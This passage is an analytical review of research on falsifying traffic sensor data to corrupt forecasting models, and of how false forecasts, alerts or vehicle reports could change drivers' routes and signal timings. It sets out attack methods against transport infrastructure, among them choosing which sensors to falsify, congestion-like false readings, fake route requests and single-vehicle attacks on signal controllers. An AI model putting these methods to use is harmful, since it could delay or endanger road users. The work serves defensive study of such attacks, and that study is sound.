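The objection about purpose applies more to the MAE than to citywide attacks in general. A saboteur or extortionist might well want to disrupt a whole city, but they would want the forecasts to be wrong on the roads and at the times where errors change the most decisions. A high MAE is weak evidence that an attack has done this.

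Zhang's main results also assume the attacker has the model, which sets an upper limit on the damage. In separate tests, Zhang crafted the false readings on a surrogate with a different design from the target. These readings increased the error for every combination of models and datasets, though by less than an attack on the target itself. In these tests, an attacker who estimated unseen readings from those of other sensors did about as well as one who saw them all. Zhang concludes that access to sensors limits an attacker more than access to the model does, so an operator shouldn't rely on keeping the model secret.

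### Attacks on five-sensor corridors

In localized tests, Zhang attacks a connected corridor of five sensors and measures the error there. One version of the attack limits how much each reading can change and pushes the forecast away from the true speed. The congestion-like version uses false readings that resemble the start of a real jam to steer the forecast towards an invented low speed. It doesn't need the true future speeds. Zhang argues that a forecasting model can't learn to ignore such readings without also ignoring real congestion.

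The table gives the results for PEMS-BAY. STTN and STAGGCN are forecasters that use attention. The last two columns estimate how much the error on the five sensors alone would add to the average over all 325, calculated as the rise on the corridor multiplied by 5/325.

| MAE in mph | Corridor, no attack | Corridor, size-limited attack | Corridor, congestion-like attack | Network rise, size-limited | Network rise, congestion-like |
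|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.9 | 6.1 | 41.1 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| STGCN | 2.1 | 8.2 | 47.3 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| DCRNN | 2.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| STTN | 2.1 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| STAGGCN | 2.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 0.07 | 1.14 |

The size-limited attack multiplied the corridor error by between 2.6 and 14.5. On METR-LA, it did so by between 2.2 and 6.9.

Zhang writes that the network-wide error barely changes but gives no figures. The estimates support this for the size-limited attack on four of the five models, where the average error would rise by less than 5%, but not for the congestion-like attack. If the normal error is about 2 mph across the network, that attack's rise of 0.6 to 1.1 mph is an increase of roughly 30% to 55%. An operator who could compare forecasts with the speeds that followed would see this increase, unless normal variation in the error masked it.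 The average would still not show where the problem was, since a small error on every road could produce the same rise.

Some of the errors are too large to represent false congestion. If true and predicted speeds both lie between 0 and about 70 mph, no error can exceed about 70 mph. Yet under the congestion-like attack, STAGGCN's average corridor error was 76.4 mph on PEMS-BAY and 105 mph on METR-LA. Its forecasts must have included negative or impossibly high speeds, which a simple range check would catch. It's unclear why this happened, since the attack is supposed to pull forecasts towards a plausible low speed.

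Zhang measures the error on the same sensors that the attack falsifies. A forecast for a road depends heavily on that road's own recent readings, so large errors there are less surprising than they would be on roads with accurate sensors. The results therefore show how far an attacker can distort forecasts for roads whose sensors they control, but not how far the errors spread to other roads.

The congestion-like attack also falsifies readings from the corridor's immediate neighbours, so the attacker needs more than five sensors. In the Los Angeles graph used by Zhu and colleagues, the average sensor has 14 links. At most four of these can go to other sensors in a five-sensor corridor, so at least ten go to sensors outside it. If Zhang's graph is similarly dense, a typical attack there would involve 15 or more sensors, or at least 7% of the network. This weakens the contrast with untargeted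 tests that falsify 10%.

### A false jam on one freeway

In Zhang's case study on PEMS-BAY, lowering the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph made Graph WaveNet predict 31 mph on a corridor where traffic was moving at 68.1 mph. A version Zhang trained to resist this attack predicted 53.9 mph. The table converts these speeds into travel times for a five-mile corridor.

| | Speed, mph | Time for five miles | Increase over true time |
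|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4 min 24 s | |
| False readings | 58.6 | 5 min 7 s | 16% |
| Forecast after adversarial training | 53.9 | 5 min 34 s | 26% |
| Forecast without a defence | 31 | 9 min 41 s | 120% |

Zhang reports that the attack makes the predicted travel time 26% longer. This figure matches the forecast of the adversarially trained model:

$$\frac{68.1}{53.9}-1 = 26\%, \qquad \frac{68.1}{31}-1 = 120\%.$$

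Without a defence, the predicted time would more than double. The 26% is what remains after adversarial training, so it understates the effect on a forecaster without that defence.

Zhang considers 26% enough to trigger rerouting, but the case study doesn't simulate drivers. Over five miles, 26% adds 70 seconds, which would matter only if another route were almost as fast. The undefended forecast adds more than five minutes and would change the best route for many more trips.

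A model's forecast may change this much because a fall from 69 to 59 mph often precedes a real jam. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, traffic at the edge of a breakdown usually either keeps flowing or drops to 10 or 20 mph, and the models they tested predicted speeds in between, around 30 to 45 mph. Graph WaveNet's forecast of 31 mph falls in that range and might reflect uncertainty about whether a jam was forming, although Graph WaveNet is a different kind of model from the ones they tested.

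### What untargeted tests are good for

Untargeted tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss. When Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun added random noise to the readings from one chosen sensor, the forecast error across the network rose by 1.7% to 2.3%. Calculated changes of a similar size at the same sensor raised it by 15% to 17%. A developer who had tested only for random faults would have concluded that bad readings from this sensor had little effect on the forecast.

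Such tests can also show how widely errors spread, which Zhang's corridor results can't. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun again falsified one sensor's data in another experiment, this time on a network of 100 Los Angeles sensors, and counted how many sensors' forecasts got worse. When they capped the change at 5 km/h, the error rose by more than 5% at 42 to 51 sensors, depending on the model, but by more than 30% at no more than one. With a cap of 20 km/h, it rose by more than 5% at about 90 sensors and by more than 30% at about 40. Unlike an average, these counts distinguish slight damage at many sensors from severe damage at a few.

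An average error is harder to interpret when the attacker falsifies many sensors. In the main test by Liu, Liu and Jiang, falsifying 10% of the sensors raised Graph WaveNet's average error on PEMS-BAY by 4.2 mph across the network. An extra error of 42 mph at the falsified sensors alone would produce the same increase. Their "local" error, which measures how far forecasts moved from their original values, also averages over every sensor, so it doesn't show where the damage occurred. For MTGNN, the network error rose by 13.9 mph, which would require an extra 141 mph at the falsified sensors if no other forecast changed. Either the damage spread to other roads or the model predicted impossible speeds. Reporting errors separately for falsified and accurate sensors would remove this ambiguity.

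Untargeted tests can supply examples for adversarial training and show operators which sensors to protect. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a model before deployment to identify the sensors whose falsified readings would do the most harm, so that operators can guard them and check their readings more closely. The tests can be useful for both purposes even if a real attacker has different knowledge or a different aim, but they can still be a poor estimate of how likely or harmful a real attack would be.

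### When the choice of sensors matters

Researchers disagree about which sensors are the weak points, partly because they falsify readings from different numbers of sensors and measure the damage in different places. The table compares results from Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (one sensor); Liu, Liu and Jiang (10% of sensors); and Zhang (five sensors). Percentages in the table are increases over the normal error, and mph figures are errors under attack.

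| Test | Where the error is measured | Sensors with most links | Random sensors | Most damaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, STGCN, PeMS | Whole network | 4.5% | Not tested | 15.2% (search for the weakest sensor) |
| 10%, Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | Whole network | 203% | 203% | 219% (gradient score) |
| 10%, STGCN, PEMS-BAY | Whole network | 126% | 105% | 239% (PageRank) |
| Five, Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | Falsified sensors | 5.2 mph | 7.0 mph | 7.0 mph (random) |
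| Five, STGCN, METR-LA | Falsified sensors | 40.2 mph | 29.7 mph | 40.2 mph (most links) |

When only one sensor was attacked, choosing the weakest did more than three times as much damage as choosing the one with the most links. Choosing the one with the largest total link weight was even less effective, at 3.2%.

When the attacker falsifies 10% of sensors, it usually matters little which ones are chosen. On Graph WaveNet, choosing sensors by gradient score barely beat choosing them at random. A large random sample will probably include some influential sensors. If 10 of the 325 Bay Area sensors were unusually influential, one sensor picked at random would be among them 3% of the time, but a random sample of 32 would include at least one about 65% of the time. Liu, Liu and Jiang also found that their method's advantage shrank as the attacker falsified more sensors.

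STGCN is an exception, because choosing sensors by PageRank with ordinary PGD added more than twice as much error as choosing them at random. On MTGNN, PageRank was less effective than random choice, and the error reached 4.8 mph instead of 5.5 mph. A rule that works on one model may fail on another because PageRank depends only on the graph, while the added error also depends on each model's learned weights.

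Zhang concludes that the choice of sensors matters less than the attacker's other resources. The results are weak evidence for this because Zhang scored each selection rule on the sensors it selected. The rules were therefore compared on different roads, some of which may be harder to forecast even without an attack.

Zhu and colleagues' results are hard to compare with the others because well-connected sensors used more of the attacker's budget. One of their other rules divided the city into geographical clusters and attacked a sensor from each. It did worse than random choice in all six tests, even though they argue that an effective attack should spread its sensors across the network. Choosing sensors that lie on many of the shortest paths through the graph beat random choice in four of the six tests, mostly by a small margin.

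Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that well-connected sensors are poor targets because accurate readings from their neighbours protect the forecast. This makes sense when only one sensor is falsified. But the sensors with the most links may also be linked to one another, for example where several freeways meet. Falsifying five of them at once would then corrupt some of the neighbours that should have protected each forecast. That could explain why well-connected sensors were the most damaging choice in three of Zhang's four tests. Scoring the same sets of sensors on their own roads and across the whole network would show whether this is right.

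## From false forecasts to drivers' routes

A false forecast creates real congestion only if it changes where people drive. It has to lengthen a predicted travel time enough for a navigation service to recommend another route, and enough drivers have to follow that advice to overload the roads they move to. The attack experiments end at the forecast, so evidence about the later steps comes from studies and incidents involving false traffic reports, false travel demand or false route advice, none of which tampered with a forecasting model's inputs.

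### Where the chain can break

Even a badly wrong forecast may not change the recommended route. The error has to affect a road at the time the driver would reach it, and a service that also relies on historical averages may pass on only part of the error.

Many drivers will never see the route advice or will ignore it. Suppose 750 drivers use a road that the forecast wrongly shows as jammed, and 40% of them use the navigation service. If the false delay changes the best route for half of those users, and 60% of that group follow the new advice, only 90 cars leave the road. An empty main road could absorb them, but a side street with a short green light might not.

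The effect on drivers also depends on the direction of the error. A forecast of a jam that doesn't exist pushes drivers away from a clear road, while a forecast that misses a real jam draws more of them into it. An attack that causes both errors at once, like the "opposite state" attack of Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, could send drivers from clear roads to jammed ones.

### User equilibrium and a two-road example

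In the standard model of route choice, drivers settle into a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching to another road. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *PRADA*, give a formal condition for this. If $t_i$ is the travel time on route $i$ and $y_i$ is the number of drivers using it, then for every other route $j$ between the same two places

$$t_i \le t_j \quad\text{whenever}\quad y_i>0.$$

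All routes in use therefore take the same time, and no unused route is faster. Zhu and colleagues point out that most systems for managing traffic across a network rely on models of this kind, which assume that travellers have accurate or nearly accurate information. This assumption fails when travellers are given a false forecast.

Suppose 1,000 cars choose between two roads. The first takes 10 + x/100 minutes and the second 15 + x/100 minutes, where x is the number of cars on that road. At equilibrium, 750 cars take the first road and 250 the second, and every trip takes 17.5 minutes. The table shows what happens when a false forecast of a jam on the first road diverts some drivers to the second.

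| Cars diverted | First road | Second road | Total time, car-minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 cars, 17.5 min | 250 cars, 17.5 min | 17,500 | |
| 125 | 625 cars, 16.25 min | 375 cars, 18.75 min | 17,187.5 | −1.8% |
| 250 | 500 cars, 15 min | 500 cars, 20 min | 17,500 | 0% |
| 400 | 350 cars, 13.5 min | 650 cars, 21.5 min | 18,700 | +6.9% |

A small diversion helps because the equilibrium isn't the most efficient way to share the roads. Each car on the first road delays about 750 others by a hundredth of a minute, or 7.5 minutes in all, and a car on the second road costs the others there only 2.5 minutes. Drivers don't take this into account when they choose. Moving the first few cars therefore saves about five minutes per car, but the saving shrinks as the second road fills up. If $d$ cars move, the total changes by

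$$-5d+\frac{d^2}{50}\ \text{car-minutes},$$

which is lowest at 125 cars and becomes positive above 250.

If all drivers see the false delay and keep switching until the two displayed times match, each minute of false delay diverts 50 cars. A false delay of 2.5 minutes would then reduce total travel time, and one of eight minutes would increase it. With the eight-minute delay, the 350 drivers who stay on the first road save four minutes each, but everyone on the second road loses four minutes, including the 250 drivers who were already using it.

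The outcome also depends on how many drivers see the forecast. If only 200 of the 1,000 see it, all 200 take the second road. The other 800 choose by experience, and over the following days they shift until the first road again carries 750 cars and the second 250, so the false jam has no lasting effect on total travel time. If 600 drivers see the false jam and believe it, the other 400 are too few to bring the first road back to 750 cars, even if they all take it. The first road then takes 14 minutes, the second takes 21, and total travel time rises by 4%.

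Real roads can slow much more abruptly than these two near capacity, so a smaller diversion could do harm if the alternative route were already nearly full.

### False jams and closures on real maps

The best-known false jam on a real map was an artwork by Simon Weckert. In February 2020, the Berlin artist released a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 smartphones through the city while empty streets changed from green to red on Google Maps. He got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a huge jam although he saw no cars nearby. He told Android Authority in *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the effect was real, but he kept the date secret in case Google retaliated against the accounts involved, which also makes the event hard to check against traffic records.

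Weckert demonstrated that false phone data could change a live map on the street where he was walking, but it isn't known whether any driver changed route. The Japan Media Arts Festival, which gave Weckert an award, says on its page about *Google Maps Hacks* that the work sent cars onto other routes. Yang and Zhu (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber Resilience Against Deceptive Information Attacks*, also write that Google Maps rerouted drivers. Neither source gives a count of diverted cars or a change in travel times. The map's colours show current traffic, so they can't be used to tell whether the false jam entered a forecast.

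Errors in Google Maps are better evidence that false information can redirect real traffic. On 10 March 2026, the map wrongly showed the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed southbound for more than half a day. According to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, many drivers left the motorway to look for detours, and the effect on city traffic was particularly severe during rush hour. In May 2025, the map showed false closures on motorways across Germany at the start of a holiday weekend. CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025), a dpa news agency report, describes lengthy detours, and Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* mentions traffic building up as drivers looked for other routes.

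None of these accounts measures the extra delay, and holiday traffic would have been heavy anyway. A closure is also a stronger signal than a jam, because a navigation service avoids a closed road however slow the alternative is. In the two-road example, if every driver believed the first road was closed, all 1,000 cars would take the second, and each would need 25 minutes, 43% more than at equilibrium. The German cases show that drivers act on false map data, but a false forecast of slow traffic would probably divert fewer of them than a false closure.

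### How many drivers would follow a false alert

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, asked 3,301 people how likely they would be to change route after receiving a text message about an accident. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% answered 6 or higher, as did 97% of 1,000 people who saw a picture of a road-closure sign. People may overstate in a survey what they would do on the road, so the researchers simulated a wide range of response rates instead of relying on these answers.

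One study simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips, in which drivers received false alerts to avoid ten stretches of road. Finding the ten most damaging targets is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for a large city. The simulated attacker instead used a rule of thumb, choosing roads that lie on many of the shortest routes.

When half of the drivers obeyed the alerts, 9.28% of all drivers had longer trips and 7.33% had shorter ones. With ten randomly chosen roads, the two groups were almost equal, at 5.49% and 5.57%. The number of trips that took at least an hour longer rose from about 1,100 when 25% of drivers obeyed to about 29,300 when 75% did. Even the larger number is less than 0.6% of all trips, so the alerts severely delayed a small minority of drivers but did not bring the city to a standstill.

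Concentrating the targets in the Loop, Chicago's business district, added more traffic to the streets right next to them than spreading them across the city. At a response rate of 75%, streets within 50 metres of a target gained about 6,500 vehicles over the day with concentrated targets and 5,900 with spread-out ones. But at 100 metres, the gain was 2,300 vehicles with concentrated targets and 5,300 with spread-out ones. Some effect was still noticeable two kilometres away.

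The simulated drivers always take the shortest route by distance, even when it is jammed, and never change route during a trip. Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't very realistic. This simplification probably exaggerates the longest delays, because real drivers would leave an overloaded detour. But it may also exaggerate the savings. When everyone takes the shortest route, some roads are overcrowded while faster ones have spare room, so a false alert that moves cars away can do more good than it would in a city where drivers already avoid jams.

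### Attacks that speed traffic up

A false jam can even shorten everyone's trip. Yang and colleagues built an example from Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic. Thirty drivers travel between the same two places. Their published totals fit a network with two narrow roads that each take x/10 units of time when x cars use them, and two wide roads that always take 2 units. One route uses the first narrow road and then a wide one, another uses a wide road and then the second narrow one, and a shortcut joins the two narrow roads.

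At equilibrium, ten drivers take each route. The shortcut's drivers use both narrow roads, so each narrow road carries 20 cars and takes 2 units. Every trip takes 4 units, for a total of 120. An attacker then makes the shortcut look congested, and the navigation service splits the drivers evenly between the other two routes. Each narrow road now carries 15 cars, every trip takes 3.5 units, and the total falls by 12.5% to 105.

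Yang and colleagues call this the "Resilience Paradox" and describe their example as carefully crafted. The saving also lasts only while drivers believe the jam is real. The shortcut would actually take only 3 units, so drivers who discovered this would have a reason to go back to it, and the old equilibrium would gradually return.

The main case study is about redirecting traffic rather than slowing it. An attacker submits route requests for people who don't exist, and the navigation service plans around traffic that will never appear. On a small network modelled on the city of Sioux Falls, the attacker wanted to raise the number of real drivers on one road from 12 to 20. This took just under 35 fake requests, nearly as many as the 40 real drivers in the whole network. The same number of fake requests had less effect when placed at random or spread evenly. Roads shared by all of a group's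 routes were unaffected because those drivers had no way to avoid them.

The experiment says little about congestion because the roads were almost empty. Yang and colleagues calculate the time on a road as

$$t = t_0\left(1+0.4\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^2\right),$$

where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road. With 20 cars, that is only 6% more than with none.

### When drivers stop trusting the advice

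Over days or weeks, drivers may notice that the advice is wrong. Ka and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, simulated this on the Sioux Falls network for 200 days, with false travel times on days 51 to 100. Each day, drivers update the time they expect on a route:

$$\text{expected}_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\text{expected}_{\text{old}}+0.3\big[(1-r)\,\text{actual}+r\,\text{displayed}\big].$$

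Drivers give the navigation service a weight $r$, which falls as they lose trust in it. At full trust, $r$ is 0.9 for connected automated vehicles, 0.7 for drivers who rely on an app and 0.3 for those who mostly go by experience. In the simulation, these groups made up 10%, 60% and 30% of traffic.

In the model, a day's advice is wrong if the displayed times differ from the true ones by more than six minutes on average. A day of wrong advice reduces trust five times as much as a day of correct advice restores it. The attack shortens the displayed times for routes through ten central road links, which draws drivers to roads that are slower than they appear. The table compares the average increase in total travel time during the attack with the increase when trust stays constant.

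| Cut in displayed times | Trust stays constant | Trust can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When drivers could lose trust in the forecasts, the mildest attack in the table did the most lasting harm because its errors were too small for them to notice. Drivers soon stopped trusting the forecasts under stronger attacks, although the strongest one first raised travel time by 54% at its peak. That attack displayed a travel time of zero for the affected routes, which any navigation service should recognize as an error.

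Applied to the first day's errors, the model's formula suggests that trust should start to fall when displayed times are cut by about 67%. In the simulation, trust started to fall at about 50%. One likely reason is that the false times drew more drivers onto the targeted roads, which slowed those roads and widened the gap between displayed and real times.

The effects were similar but smaller on a larger network based on Anaheim, California. Cutting displayed times by 70% raised travel time by 14.5% when trust stayed constant and by 2.2% when it could fall. The choice of targets also mattered. When Ka and Ukkusuri picked ten links at random in Sioux Falls and cut displayed times by 30%, total travel time was about 1% lower than without an attack, which they treat as no effect.

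In the strongest case, traffic returned to normal immediately after the attack, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover. During that time, drivers would be slower to follow accurate advice about a real accident. The recovery time is uncertain because Ka and Ukkusuri didn't estimate the trust parameters from observations of real drivers.

False congestion might be harder for drivers to detect than the false free flow in this model, which they discover when they get stuck. Drivers who avoid a road that looks jammed never find out that it was clear. The model's measure of error reflects this because it weights each route by the number of drivers who use it. If a false jam emptied a road, the error there would hardly count, and trust in the service could survive. Ka and Ukkusuri didn't test such an attack.

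### Self-correction and feedback

Fresh readings can remove a false jam from a map before many drivers respond. Android Authority reported Weckert's finding that the map showed normal traffic again when a car passed his handcart at normal speed. The false jam appeared only when the street was otherwise empty. A busy freeway would have many more phones whose readings could offset false data. Google told CarAdvice that it continuously refreshes its traffic data from various sources.

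This protection weakens if the false jam drives away the cars whose data would correct it. It also depends on where the false information comes from. The false closure of the A3 stayed on the map for more than half a day. Google said after the 2025 errors that its map information came from third-party providers, public sources and users, so a false closure may persist even when phone data show moving traffic. Cars passing a falsified road sensor at full speed don't change what it reports, so the forecaster would need accurate data from neighbouring sensors or phones to detect the error.

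Accurate readings on the alternative road also limit the damage. In the two-road example, an eight-minute false delay diverts 400 cars rather than all 750 because the service shows the second road slowing as cars move onto it. But this works only if the service responds quickly. Suppose everyone follows advice based on the previous set of travel times. A false jam sends all 1,000 cars to the second road, which then takes 25 minutes, while the empty first road takes 10. The service sends everyone back, and the first road then takes 20 minutes and the second 15, so it sends them all to the second road again. The average trip takes 22.5 minutes, 29% more than at equilibrium, and the swings continue after the false data stop.

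A good navigation service would avoid this by dividing drivers among several routes and accounting for the traffic its own advice creates, as the service modelled by Yang and colleagues does. They also tested a rule that limits how far new recommendations can differ from a driver's usual ones. The rule reduced the effect of the fake requests, but it would also slow the response to a real jam.

Feedback could also turn a falsely predicted jam into a real one. If many drivers left a freeway at the same exit, the queue on the ramp could back up onto the freeway and slow the traffic there. Accurate sensors would then detect the jam that the false forecast had predicted. Whether this happens depends on the exit's capacity and on how many drivers respond at once, so measuring the forecast alone can't show whether an attack's effects would correct themselves or grow.

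### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the whole chain, in which falsified sensor readings change a trained model's forecasts, the forecasts change drivers' routes, and the resulting traffic, real or simulated, produces the next set of readings. Zhang produced a false jam on a Bay Area freeway, but only in the forecast. The traffic simulations of Waniek and colleagues and of Ka and Ukkusuri include drivers, but they start with false alerts or false travel times that the researchers chose themselves.

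Ka and Ukkusuri cite a 2025 study by Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos in which fake users of a navigation service raised average travel time by about 20%, although they made up only 3% of its users. The false data came from invented vehicles rather than road sensors.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) connects more of the steps in one simulation. It injects false messages into communication between vehicles and tracks how they affect each vehicle's decisions and the resulting traffic. The test scenario has 1,870 vehicles departing over 50 minutes. The framework stores what each message reports separately from the vehicle's true state, so researchers can compare the two. The sent and received records of a message share an identifier, so researchers can trace it from sender to receiver.

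A similar simulation could test attacks on forecasting models. Researchers would falsify the readings from some of the simulated sensors, feed the sensor data to a trained model, and route a chosen share of drivers by its forecast. The sensors would then record the resulting traffic, and the attacker could falsify those readings too. Comparing total travel time in this run and in an identical run without the attack would give the delay it caused. Repeating this with different shares of drivers following the advice would show how many have to respond before a false jam does more harm than good.

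## Effects on traffic signals and public transport

A false forecast could also affect traffic through signals that use forecasts, though few signals appear to do so. Drivers can ignore a navigation app but have to stop at a red light, so the forecast could delay them even if they didn't trust it.

### How signals use traffic data

A fixed signal plan repeats the same sequence of green and red times, often with separate versions for rush hour, midday and night. Engineers design it from past traffic counts. It uses no live data, so a falsified reading or a false forecast cannot change it while it runs.

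Other signals respond to the vehicles on the road. In the simplest version, the light stays green while a detector near the stop line registers a steady flow of cars, and can change once there is a gap. Adaptive control adjusts many junctions together, and can change how they divide green time between directions, how long a full cycle lasts, and when each junction turns green relative to its neighbours.

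A National Academies review from about 2010 classified ten adaptive signal systems by whether their control was reactive or proactive. SCATS, developed in Sydney and one of the most widely used systems, was the only purely reactive one. It measures traffic in one interval and adjusts the signals afterwards. Three were purely proactive, and the other six combined the two methods. The British system SCOOT, for example, divides the green time proactively but sets the cycle length reactively.

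"Proactive" here means only that a system estimates the traffic about to reach a junction, usually from detectors further up the road. A car that passes a detector 300 metres away at 50 km/h arrives about 22 seconds later. False detector data could mislead such a system, but it doesn't use a network-wide forecast. The review found no hard evidence that proactive systems work better than reactive ones.

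Only signals that use forecasts to set their timings are exposed to attacks on those forecasts. An early system of this type, built for New York City, fed detector data into a detailed traffic simulation and tested several control strategies within 15 minutes. A person then had to confirm the chosen strategy.

### How common forecast-based control is

Most American agencies with traffic signals don't use adaptive control of any kind. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports that, among those with signals, 36% of state transport districts and 21% of local agencies used it in 2023. Of those that used it, 86% of the districts and 55% of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. So only about 5% of districts and 9% of local agencies with signals had it at a quarter or more of their junctions.

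The share that relies on forecasts is unknown. The department's survey questionnaire, *2023 Arterial Management Survey Instrument* (2023), defines adaptive control as adjusting signals to "the current traffic", and its signal-control questions don't mention forecasts. An agency whose staff choose signal plans from a forecast might not count as using adaptive control.

The known examples come mostly from software vendors. In York, England, a program called PTV Optima continually predicts traffic for the next 15 minutes and tests different signal timings against the prediction. Control-room staff can then apply the best plan. Traffic Technology Today's *PTV's Optima goes live with real-time predictive signal adaptation in York* reports that the project, which covered only certain junctions, shortened peak journey times by up to 8%. Staff had previously watched cameras and social media and changed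 the signals by hand. PTV Group's *York integrates UK's first city-wide real-time transport model with PTV Optima* calls York's real-time transport model the first used for live traffic management in Britain, which suggests that such systems were rare.

Traffic Technology Today also names Rome, Strasbourg, Turin, Lublin, Vienna and Taichung as users of the software, though they may not all use it to set signals. The software company Aimsun lists a similar system in central Florida that simulates possible responses to congestion and ranks them for operators.

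These products appear to predict traffic with simulations rather than the graph neural networks in the attack studies. A conventional simulation has no learned weights for an attacker to exploit, but false readings could still spread through it. The York model uses data from surrounding roads to estimate traffic on roads that have little data of their own. If a sensor on a surrounding road reported a false jam, there might be no accurate local reading to offset the error.

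### What a false forecast could do to a junction

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a signal controller uses a forecast corrupted by an attack, so the risk is inferred.

Suppose a main road and a side street cross, each carrying 700 vehicles an hour. The signals repeat every 90 seconds, with 80 seconds of green to share, and one vehicle per road can pass every two seconds of green. An equal split lets 800 vehicles an hour through on each road. The operator then receives a false forecast of a long queue on the main road and gives that road 55 seconds of green and the side street 25.

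| | Green per cycle | Capacity, vehicles per hour | Traffic, vehicles per hour | Queue growth, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each road, equal split | 40 s | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Main road, false forecast | 55 s | 1,100 | 700 | 0 |
| Side street, false forecast | 25 s | 500 | 700 | 200 |

After 15 minutes, 50 extra vehicles are waiting on the side street. When the operator restores the old plan, the street can clear only 100 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another half hour to disappear. The extra waiting adds up to about 19 vehicle-hours. If each road carried only 400 vehicles an hour, the side street would still have enough green time to prevent a lasting queue.

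Local detectors could limit the damage. Some adaptive systems, including SCATS, let the controller at the junction end a green early when no more cars are coming. The main road in the example needs only about 35 seconds of green per cycle, so the controller could return much of the unused time to the side street. Other systems, such as RHODES, don't leave this decision to the local controller.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard against false forecasts than against false reports of current traffic. An operator who sees an empty road on camera can reject a report that it is jammed now, but the same picture doesn't disprove a forecast that it will be jammed in 15 minutes. The operator could compare the forecast with the usual traffic at that hour, but might then reject correct forecasts of unusual traffic, which are the most useful ones.

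The effect also depends on how operators respond to a predicted jam. They might hold traffic back at earlier junctions instead of giving the road more green time. A false prediction of congestion would then leave a clear road underused and create queues upstream. A forecast that missed a real jam could send more traffic into it.

### False vehicle reports at a junction

Studies of attacks on traffic signals have falsified data that goes straight to the signal controllers, without passing through a network traffic forecasting model. They show that, at least in simulation, false data can cause signals to create queues of vehicles.

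In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied I-SIG, a signal control system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and I-SIG estimates when each one will reach the junction, then looks for the signal plan with the least total delay. Developers had tested it at real junctions in Arizona and California, where it reduced delay by 26.6%.

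In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. If delay without I-SIG is 100, the system lowers it to 73.4 and the attack raises it to

$$73.4 \times 1.681 = 123.4,$$

so traffic is 23.4% worse off than if the city had never installed the system.

One vehicle could do this much harm because of a compromise in how the roadside computer plans the signals. It has only a few seconds to compute a plan, so it plans a limited number of signal stages ahead. It first selects the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then picks the one with the least delay. A single vehicle that appears to be arriving late can therefore determine the plan for all the others.

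A faster computer would not remove the whole problem. Until about 95% of vehicles broadcast their data, I-SIG has to use the data it receives to estimate where the other vehicles are. Chen and colleagues found that a false report could distort this estimate and cause congestion. This resembles the way errors spread through a road graph, because one false report changes the system's estimates for vehicles that sent no data.

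They also simulated the attack on a map of a real junction, using an hour of traffic counted from video. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them, which jammed whole approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. I-SIG predicts arrivals only at its own junction and only from each vehicle's reported movement, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on network forecasts.

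### A learned controller in Cologne

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked a controller that had learned by trial and error to shorten queues and waiting times. The controller ran a simulated copy of a real junction in Cologne, choosing every ten seconds which directions got a green light. It based each choice on the reported queue in each lane and how long the first car had waited, without using a traffic-prediction model.

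The attacker could see and falsify data for only one of the four approaches, and could only make the queues there look longer. The table shows the effect of adding up to ten nonexistent vehicles per lane.

| Average wait, seconds | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| Vehicles on the attacker's approach | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Vehicles on the other three approaches | 3.2 | 14.8 |
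| All vehicles, 20% less traffic | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| All vehicles, 20% more traffic | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| All vehicles, average of five retrained controllers | 5.4 | 11.9 |

The figures for both approaches can be below the overall average because the overall figures cover every vehicle in the simulation, while the approach figures cover only the lanes that the signals control.

Traffic on the other approaches fared worse because the controller gave the attacker's approach 66% of the green time instead of 46%. Zhu and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that false roadside data could have this effect, helping one group of vehicles and delaying the rest. They had a corrupted forecast in mind, but the Cologne attack worked without one.

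The controller in the main test was unusually vulnerable. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, all five did worse under attack, but the average wait roughly doubled instead of tripling.

An operator who responded to the attack by switching from the learned controller to the fixed plan would have more than doubled the average wait, to 38.9 seconds. A fixed plan better suited to the junction would narrow the gap, but the comparison shows that a large percentage increase in delay isn't enough reason to give up adaptive control. In the I-SIG study, by contrast, the worst attack eliminated the system's entire benefit.

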